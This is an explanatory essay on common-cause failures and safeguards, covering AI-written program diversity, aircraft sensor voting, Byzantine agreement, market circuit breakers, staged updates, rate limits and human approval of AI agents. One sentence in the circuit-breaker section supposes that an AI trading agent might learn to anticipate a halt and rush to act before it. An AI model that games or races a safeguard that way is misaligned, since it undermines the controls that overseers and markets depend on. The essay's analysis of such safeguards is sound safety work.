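Many of the shared faults were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions.

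#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, a small problem and too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that UCLA's experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the main UCLA study had tested for independence. A later NASA experiment did test for it, using a development process close to UCLA's, and also found that programs failed together more often than independence would predict. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team. The use of students remains a weakness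 of both Knight and Leveson's experiment and the UCLA experiments.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same mistake. If they fail in different ways, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. The Swedish railway signals could safely turn red when their two programs disagreed, but a missile defence system has no equivalent safe state.

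Majority voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. Single programs failed on average in about 700 of a million tests, while groups of three that voted failed in about 40. The failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in only about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold.

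Testing cannot easily confirm the assumption that failures are independent. The US aviation regulator's standard for critical systems amounts to no more than one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such levels.

### The experiment repeated with AI

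AI has made it cheap to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
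| Tests in which two or more should fail, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Tests in which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million tests, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs were more reliable individually, but they gained much less from voting. When they failed together, it was often in large groups, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in programs written by several companies' agents and in all three programming languages.

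Over half of the single-program failures came from one very unreliable program. Voting worked well against that program's mistakes because other programs rarely made the same ones. It did little against mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed in 419 tests. Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the overall improvement as strong evidence that the method is useful.

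In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a little. Using different models helped most, but voting still achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

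### Voting on three aircraft

Aircraft measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so flight computers may push the nose down. A false reading can therefore make a computer put the aircraft into a needless dive or fail to prevent a real stall. The three aircraft described here used conventional automation with no learned model.

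The original Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its automatic nose-down system, MCAS, used only one at a time. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and prevents MCAS from acting if they disagree. Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but not which sensor is wrong, so MCAS can only shut off and leave the pilots to fly without it.

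#### Qantas 72

With three sensors, a computer can in principle ignore a faulty one that disagrees with the other two. The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008 had three air data units. One began sending brief spikes of false data, while the other two worked normally throughout. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, explains how the bad data still reached the controls.

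The flight computers compared all three angles but normally steered by the average of the first two. If either of the first two jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading without checking it. This filter worked against a single spike, but a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. The faulty unit gave 50.6°, the second unit gave 2.3°, and the computers used the average, about 26°.

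They pushed the nose down so abruptly that people without seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. Taking the middle of the three readings would have given about 2.3°.

The aircraft also had three main flight computers, which protected against a broken computer but not against a flaw in the method all three used to process the angle. After the first dive, an internal check removed the first computer from control of the aircraft's pitch. Less than three minutes later, more spikes arrived, and a second computer, now in charge, ordered another, milder dive.

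ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus has since changed the method so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

#### XL Airways Germany 888T

Voting also fails when two sensors go wrong in the same way. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand.

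Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and froze at cruising altitude, FlightGlobal reported. With two sensors stuck, the automatic stall protection did not work, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The crew did not know this when they slowed at low altitude to test the protection, and they lost control. Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training in such test flights.

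When two of three sensors freeze at similar angles, the working one looks faulty. The ATSB describes this danger in the A330 and A340, whose computers would reject the correct reading if the other two were wrong by similar amounts. Airbus had considered that case and judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". That may be fair for unrelated failures, but one careless rinse can let water into every sensor on an aircraft. More sensors of the same kind would not have helped if water had reached them too. An estimate of the angle from airspeed, weight and engine power might have exposed the error, because it would not use the frozen sensors.

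Different measurements are useful only if something can still fly the aircraft when they disagree. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447 in 2009. The flight control system correctly rejected the data, Flight Safety Foundation reports, but the aircraft fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

### When a faulty part sends conflicting messages

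Simple voting relies on every voter receiving the same readings, but a faulty part may send different messages to different recipients. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared this problem to that of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A method that lets the working parts agree despite such faults is called *Byzantine agreement*.

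Suppose a faulty radar reports "hostile" to one launch computer, B, and "friendly" to another, C. The computers then exchange what they received, so B has "hostile" from the radar and "friendly" from C. B would have the same reports if the radar were working and C were faulty, so no program running on B could determine which one is faulty.

Adding a third computer, D, solves the problem. Each computer tells the other two what the radar sent it, then follows the majority of its three reports. If the radar is faulty, all three computers have the same reports and reach the same decision. If one computer is faulty, each of the others still has two correct reports, which can outvote the false one.

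In general, tolerating *f* faulty nodes requires at least 3*f* + 1 nodes in total, so four nodes can tolerate one fault and seven can tolerate two. Digital signatures can reduce the number needed, because they prevent a node from misreporting what another node sent.

The formula applies whatever causes the faults, but designers often choose *f* by assuming that faults are independent. Suppose a system of ten nodes can tolerate three faults, and each node has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that four or more nodes fail is about 2 in 10 billion. If all ten also run the same software, and it has a flaw that disables them all in one mission out of 100,000, the system is almost 50,000 times as likely to exceed three faults.

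Dividing the nodes among different software families can restore the protection if no family has more than *f* nodes. This requires at least four families, since dividing 3*f* + 1 nodes among three would leave at least *f* + 1 in one family. Four families of AI models would provide this protection only if a flaw in one was unlikely to appear in another, which the measured overlap in models' errors makes doubtful.

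Byzantine agreement guarantees that the working nodes agree, not that they are right. If ten vehicles receive the same false satellite position, they can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on the wrong place.

### Mixing models or varying the rules

If millions of investors take advice from a few AI models, financial regulators could encourage a wider mix of models or change the automatic rules that turn advice into trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market for shares in 20 large American companies.

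In the main version, AI advisers managed 5% of the market, and about 80% of them used the same model provider. Each adviser formed opinions about individual shares. Under separate automatic rules for reducing risk, half of the advisers sold shares when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

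| Change | Effect on the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% (margin of error 5 points) |
| Much more personal advice for each client | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A breaker that limits the advisers' daily trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the automatic rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, breaker and varied settings together | −63% (margin of error 4 points) |

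A wider mix of models hardly mattered because an adviser that liked one share mostly sold others to buy it, which barely moved the market as a whole. The market fell when many advisers cut their holdings at once, and the automatic rules made them do this whichever model they used. The three measures that worked had no measurable cost to clients.

The best remedy also depended on the rule. For rules that respond to volatility, varying the settings cut the fall by 65% and spreading the trades cut it by 19%. For rules that respond to losses, spreading the trades cut the fall by 34%, but varying the settings made no clear difference. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, so a regulator would need to test a remedy against the rules firms actually use.

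A wider mix of models helped when the error began in one provider's model. Kohli fed false bad news into a single provider for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of advisers, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the false news, the mix made almost no difference.

#### The opposing argument

By contrast, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many agents share a model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are. The two are US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and their August paper is mathematical. In their analysis, separating the agents into groups, or making them different enough that an attack on one does not work on another, limits the spread between agents. But only preventing the harmful action in advance, or ending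 the dependence on the shared model, reduces the common risk. Nagaraj and Lee therefore advise limiting reliance on any single model before trouble starts.

Kohli answers the paper directly, arguing that prevention should target synchronised rules as well as the choice of model. The two arguments differ mainly in their assumptions:

- **Where the error begins.** Nagaraj and Lee start from a fault in the shared model. In Kohli's main simulation, the models work normally, and the selling begins when similar rules respond to the same market prices.
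- **Whether the harm can be undone.** Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot replace prevention when an action is irreversible and no review can intercept it. Kohli's advisers make trades that a breaker can delay, and prices gradually recover.
- **Whether actions cancel out.** Kohli's advisers hold similar opinions about individual shares, but each one's purchases and sales largely offset each other, so even shared opinions barely move the market as a whole. If a shared model turned against shares in general, the advisers would all sell together, as in the test with false news.

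The results are therefore compatible. Neither shows how large the danger is in practice, because Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative and Kohli's advisers are simple programs, not language models. Past accidents give some support to Kohli's emphasis on rules. Portfolio insurance in 1987 and the data centres' dip counters in 2024 caused trouble through shared rules, without any learned model. For weapons, Nagaraj and Lee's assumption about irreversible harm fits better, since nobody can reverse a missile strike.

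### A test for useful diversity

Before adding diversity, a designer should ask whether the parts differ in the source of the shared error: the input, the model, or the trigger (the rule or event that makes them act).

| Shared cause | Example | Difference that helps | Difference that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Rain blurs the picture that every classifier receives | A sensor that rain does not affect | Another classifier using the same radar |
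| Model | Every site's classifier mistakes one type of airliner for a missile | A classifier without that blind spot | More sites with the same classifier |
| Trigger | Every driverless car asks for help at a dark traffic signal | Rules that let some cars proceed without asking | A different driving model with the same rule |

A system may need more than one of these differences. Each can also introduce new faults, so the designer needs evidence that the parts fail separately. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one part fails 20 of 1,000 tests and another fails 30, we would expect 20 × 30/1,000 = 0.6 shared failures if they failed independently. If they share 15, the second part is a poor backup for the first, even if the two look very different. The tests should include rare and difficult conditions, because the AI-written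 programs in that study failed together even more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones.

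## Which barriers stop a failure from spreading?

Diversity makes it less likely that many parts will fail together but cannot rule this out. Once a failure has begun, barriers can limit the damage by stopping the system, splitting it up, slowing it down or making it wait for a person. Every barrier also blocks some useful actions, and most depend on sensors and rules that can be wrong.

### Halts

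A *circuit breaker* is a rule or device that halts or limits activity when a reading crosses a threshold. One imposed the five-second pause that preceded the recovery of E-mini futures in 2010. US share trading has two main kinds, both of which follow fixed rules and use no learned model.

The market-wide breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The rules for single shares and funds, called *limit up-limit down*, forbid trades outside a price band around the average price over the last five minutes. If prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share or fund pauses for at least five minutes.

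Regulators and exchanges have repeatedly revised the market-wide circuit-breaker thresholds. The table draws on the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a committee of exchanges advised by trading firms, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which made the current rules permanent.

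| Adopted | Thresholds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19% | Share prices rose, so by 1996 the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Both tripped on 27 October 1997, at 4.5% and 7.2%, and the industry judged them too low. |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | The 2010 flash crash reached about 9% and tripped none of them. |
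| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20%, using the S&P 500 | The 7% threshold tripped four times in March 2020. |

#### Too many separate halts

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in foreign markets, a surge of sell orders reached US exchanges. Trading in individual shares and funds paused 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to the New York Stock Exchange report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,058 pauses in 327 of these products, while 80% of all such products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

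Traders normally value such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of two shares. One has fallen 10%, and the other is not trading but may have fallen by up to 20%. The fund has lost between 5% and 15%, and a cautious buyer will offer a price that assumes close to a 15% loss. That offer may be low enough to pause trading in the fund as well.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. More than 60% of them came when prices were rising too fast. At the time, the price bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large fund could fall 10% before reaching its limit but could rise only 5% after 9:45. If each band were based on the latest price, a fund that had dropped from $100 to $90 in one step would have hit the upper limit at $94.50 and again at about $99.20 on its way back.

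The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped, partly because the index that served as its sensor included out-of-date prices. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC staff summary, the index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE. By 9:35, only 38% of the NYSE-listed companies in the index had opened. The official index therefore fell by no more than 5.2%, while a fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%.

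Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side led to the pauses, so the pauses did not start the trouble. Wilson and colleagues add that a large fund of Nasdaq shares also became hard to trade, although all the shares it held had opened on time. The NYSE had an interest in making that point, since shares listed on it had opened late.

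Trading pauses may still have worsened trading conditions that morning. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the same index. In one fund, the gap between buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times its normal size between two pauses, compared with about six times in the other two. The same shortage of buyers could have caused both the pauses and the gap, so the comparison at most suggests that the pauses contributed.

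Exchanges have since changed how trading restarts. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), a paused share or fund can resume trading only after its main exchange holds an auction. If buyers and sellers do not match, the auction runs longer and accepts a wider range of prices. The SEC also approved ending the double-width morning bands.

Bloomberg's *BlackRock calls for halting stock market* (2015) reported that the investment company BlackRock wanted to go further and stop the entire market once enough shares had paused. A full stop would have spared traders from pricing funds with half the information missing, but it would also have stopped the four-fifths of exchange-traded products that were trading without a pause. In InvestmentNews' *BlackRock proposes shutting stock market down when volatility spikes*, the SEC's director of trading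 and markets said it was good that no market-wide halt had occurred. Under the permanent rules of 2022, a market-wide halt still depends only on the index.

#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt stops shareholders from selling, so traders who expect one may sell early and trigger it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who demand a lower price for shares they may soon be unable to sell. In the model, as the market nears the threshold, prices swing more and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020 broadly fitted this pattern. But the breaker may not have caused the larger swings, because a market near the threshold has already fallen a long way, and falling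 markets tend to be volatile anyway.

In January 2016, China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It tripped on two of its first four days, and regulators scrapped it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of accurate prices.

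The American halts of March 2020 are evidence against this. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell about 6% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold, so neither threshold seemed to pull prices towards it. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges have a stake in their own safeguards, and four halts are a small sample. The SEC accepted that the halts did no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, and trading normally calms down after the opening even without a halt.

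The width of the threshold may explain much of the difference. China's market was more volatile than America's, yet its first threshold was tighter and its second was only two percentage points from the first. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds well outside a market's usual swings and to look for direct signs of disorder, not just a low price. The magnet effect also requires participants that can anticipate a halt and rush to act before it, which a voltage relay cannot do but an AI trading agent might learn to do.

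### Separation

A grid can contain a failure by *islanding*, which means splitting into regions that each run on their own supply. An island keeps running only if its generators can match its demand. If an island has 10,000 MW of demand but only 8,000 MW of generation, its frequency drops, and within seconds generators start to disconnect to protect themselves. *Automatic load shedding* prevents this by cutting off some customers when the frequency falls to a set level. Disconnecting 2,000 MW of demand leaves the other 80% with power.

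Both barriers operated in Europe on 4 November 2006, using conventional relays with no learned model. A German utility had switched off a line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Another line then overloaded, and a cascade split the continental grid into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW, and it lost more when wind turbines and other generators disconnected. Relays cut off about 17,000 MW of demand, leaving some 15 million households without power. But the western grid did not collapse, and operators rejoined the three parts within 40 minutes.

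The grid's split that night was unplanned. In a planned scheme, engineers choose the boundaries in advance so that supply and demand roughly match on each side. An island can also help the rest of the grid recover. In the North American blackout of 2003, one island, mostly in western New York, kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand, and operators used it to restart neighbouring areas.

Load shedding does harm when the relay responds to the wrong quantity, as in Spain in 2025, where disconnecting customers raised a voltage that was already too high. It can also worsen a shortage by disconnecting rooftop solar panels. A district that uses 50 MW while its panels produce 60 MW supplies 10 MW to the grid, so cutting it off makes the shortage 10 MW worse. A relay that also measures the direction of the power flow can avoid this.

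Designers of other networks can separate effectors by limiting how many one decision can command. If a single label from an air defence classifier can launch missiles from twelve launchers, one mistake could fire all twelve. With a limit of two launchers, it could fire only two. The drawback is that in a real attack by twelve missiles, the site needs at least six decisions to fire from all its launchers. The limit also protects poorly against common-cause failures. If ten sites share a classifier and it mislabels the same group of aircraft at every site, they can still fire from 20 launchers in total.

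### Staged release

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software, which looks for attacks on Windows computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a file of detection settings. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, both it and Windows crashed. Earlier files had not used the 21st piece, so tests had not exposed the mismatch, and a fault in an automatic checker let the file pass. The failure did not involve a learned model.

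CrowdStrike already released updates to its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent settings files to every machine at once, because it used them to respond quickly to new attacks. The company withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not download the repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the incident, the company began releasing these files in stages, let customers decide when to accept them, and added a check on the number of inputs. In 2025 Microsoft announced that security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also began work on letting their products run outside the *kernel*, the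 core of Windows, in which one faulty program can crash the whole computer.

Releasing a security update in stages can make the machines that receive it last easier to attack. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that attackers can study a newly released repair to discover the weakness it fixes. Breeden wants faster repairs across the financial system, but she also cites CrowdStrike as an example of an update that caused disruption. A short first stage to check only for crashes is a reasonable compromise, since most crashes appear within minutes.

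Staged release works much less well for rare errors. Suppose a new classifier mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and one air defence site tries it for a week on 100 flights a day. The error has about a 7% chance of appearing in those 700 flights. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the site would have to watch about 30,000 flights, or 300 days of traffic. A learned model therefore needs tests on deliberately difficult cases as well as a staged release.

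### Limits on rate and authority

A control loop that acts every 10 milliseconds takes 3,000 actions in the 30 seconds a reviewer might need to understand a problem. If the designer limits it to five evenly spaced actions a minute, it takes only two or three in that time. The spacing is necessary because a limit on the count alone would let the loop take all five actions in its first 50 milliseconds.

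Each limit must cover the right group of parts. If each of 200 vehicles is capped at five actions a minute, the fleet can still take 1,000 actions a minute. The fleet therefore also needs a shared cap, like the circuit breaker on AI advisers' trading in Kohli's simulation.

A limit on *authority* restricts the size of an action rather than its frequency. On the original Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS lacked adequate limits of either kind. It could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. The redesigned MCAS acts only once for each high reading, so a false reading can still cause a disturbance, but the system cannot keep adding to it. Its push is also never stronger than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

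The same limits can block a correction. Wilson and colleagues report that on 24 August 2015, some trading firms reached risk limits that US rules required them to set, and staff had to override the limits by hand before the firms could buy more. The limits applied equally to purchases that would have steadied the market and to orders from a program running out of control.

A rate limit can also make a feedback loop unstable by adding delay. In 1993 a Swedish Gripen fighter crashed at an air display in Stockholm after the pilot moved the stick faster than the control surfaces could follow. The aircraft lagged behind his commands, so he overcorrected, and the swings grew until he ejected. The Gripen's limit was physical, but a software cap causes the same kind of lag. Designers therefore need to test a rate limit during a severe disturbance, when the system is most likely to reach it.

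### Degraded modes

When a network loses its central controller, its parts can either stop or keep running on simpler local rules. Power stations have used such rules for a century. Many generators raise their output when they measure a fall in frequency and lower it when they measure a rise, without instructions from a control room. With a common setting, a fall from 50 to 49.75 Hz makes a generator raise its output by 10% of its capacity. This keeps supply close to demand while the control room is down, but the frequency does not show whether a distant line is overloaded.

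A simpler mode usually has fewer protections. After Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, the autopilot switched off and the flight controls changed to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The automation, which was conventional rather than AI-driven, changed modes as its designers intended.

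Weapon designers face a harder choice about what a unit may do when it loses contact with headquarters. In 2003, a Patriot battery with poor contact shot down a Tornado jet in self-defence, killing the crew. They might have survived if the battery had lost its authority to fire when contact was poor. But under that rule, an enemy could disarm a battery by jamming its radio. One compromise is to let an isolated battery fire only at objects that several kinds of sensor identify as missiles.

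A fallback may also protect one part at the expense of the rest, as when Northern Virginia's data centres all switched to batteries at the same time. Breeden's speech considers a shared fallback, Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which since 2022 has prepared banks to provide each other's basic services during disruption. She asks whether important financial firms elsewhere need similar arrangements, completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their main systems from scratch.

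### Human approval

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a conventional automated early-warning system in the Soviet Union reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

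Petrov later explained that a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. So he had several minutes, knowledge that was not on the screen, a second kind of sensor and the freedom to disagree with the warning, but he said he had still been far from certain. He did not control any missiles himself, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real. Much of the story also rests on his own account.

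Human approval adds little protection when those conditions are missing. If a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, wrong decisions still go ahead in 0.1% of all cases. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's own label might catch 10% of the errors, which leaves 0.9%. Long periods without errors make this worse because people stop paying close attention, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

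Approval can also become a bottleneck. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each decision can handle 120 an hour, so an AI agent that asks for approval once a second would need 30 reviewers. With only one, either the requests pile up, as they did when Waymo's cars encountered dark traffic signals, or the reviewer spends a second on each and approves them without properly checking.

Breeden concluded that relying on a human in the loop for every action by a financial agent "is unlikely to be realistic". People could instead set limits in advance and approve only actions that are unusually large or hard to reverse. The software would still have to make the important decision of which actions are exceptional. A limit on the amount of money or the number of effectors is easier to enforce than an instruction to ask about anything risky.

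She also asked, as a research question rather than a policy proposal, whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Such a breaker would need to distinguish a shared AI fault from genuine bad news, which a price threshold cannot do. The Bank of England's simulations may provide some clues, because they look for "herding" among AI agents during heavy selling (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

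### Flash war

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, coined the term *flash war* for a military version of the flash crash. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes how the autonomous weapons of two opposing forces might react to each other so quickly that a minor clash escalates before commanders can intervene. He points out that stock exchanges can halt trading, but no comparable authority can halt a war.

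The halts in American stock trading in March 2020 show how much a common authority can do. Before each halt, the exchanges and regulators joined the same telephone call and kept it open until trading resumed. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped in time. But opposing armies have no shared trigger or common switch for a halt, and they have good reason to suspect that a message asking for a pause is a trick.

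The analogy with markets has weaknesses, however. Trading orders arrive in fractions of a second and a firm can send millions, whereas aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. Scharre's scenario therefore fits cyberattacks and closely packed swarms of drones better than fleets a thousand kilometres apart. The incentives also differ, because a trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals, but few governments would accept an accidental war in exchange for a faster response. Rival governments may still seek faster responses if each fears that the other will fire first.

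Leaders also have to decide to continue a clash before it becomes a war. In March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. People had time to find out what had happened, which an automatic response would not have allowed, so this case supports keeping human approval for retaliation more than it refutes Scharre.

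Rivals can also agree on partial substitutes for a referee. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and in 1972 agreed on rules for encounters between their navies. Hotlines work at human speed, though, and a limit inside a weapon's software is hard for the other side to verify.

One country can sometimes stop an exchange of automatic launches without an agreement with the other. Suppose each launch by country A triggers an average of 1.5 launches by country B's automatic systems, and each of those triggers 1.5 by A's. Every round multiplies the number of launches by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If A limits its systems to an average of 0.4 launches for each one by B, the factor falls to 0.6. An exchange that starts with one launch by A then dies out after an average of 2.5 launches by A and 3.75 by B. A has to absorb more attacks than it returns, and its restraint works only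 if B's systems are reacting automatically and not carrying out a planned attack.

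## Are accidents inevitable in such systems?

Safeguards such as circuit breakers, spare sensors and approval steps add parts that can fail or interact badly with the rest of the system. Charles Perrow concluded that no amount of care can rule out a serious accident in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Other researchers have disputed almost every step of his reasoning.

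### Perrow's argument

His case rests on five premises:

1. Every part, person and procedure fails sometimes. "Nothing is perfect, no matter how hard people try," as Perrow wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011).
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.
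4. Extra safety devices add complexity, so they create new ways to fail.
5. Tight coupling demands central control and complexity demands local control, and no organisation can provide both.

Perrow concluded that such a system will have a system accident sooner or later. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He therefore advised designers to simplify the system or loosen its coupling. If they can do neither, and an accident could be catastrophic, he thought society should abandon the system. SINTEF notes that he applied this advice to large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons.

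Perrow's critics accept that safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke loose in the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Backups can also make people overconfident. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because its joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Both seals failed, and all seven astronauts died. But such cases do not establish that safety devices cause as many accidents as they prevent.

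The fifth premise is that such systems need two conflicting kinds of control. When trouble spreads in seconds, people have no time to confer, so they must follow drilled orders from a control centre with a view of the whole system. But drills don't cover unexpected failures, so people on the spot must also be free to investigate and improvise. Suppose a technician at an electricity substation sees a relay about to disconnect a healthy line. Overriding the relay might keep the line in service, but the control room may be relying on that disconnection to protect the next region.

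### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They started with US Navy aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and a Californian nuclear power plant, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, soon joined them. They called their subjects *high-reliability organisations*.

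Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts acknowledged in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that, according to earlier studies, most organisations of this kind would fail spectacularly at some point. Aircraft carriers seemed to be an exception. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, reported that a carrier typically completed over 10,000 landings in six months without an accident. Its crew moved aircraft around the crowded deck more than 600 times a day, and two aircraft touched in about one of every 7,000 moves, or roughly once every 12 days.

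The researchers attributed this record to several habits. Crew members trained continuously and watched each other's work, and at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Orders normally came down through the ranks, but even the most junior sailor could abort a landing, and in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions.

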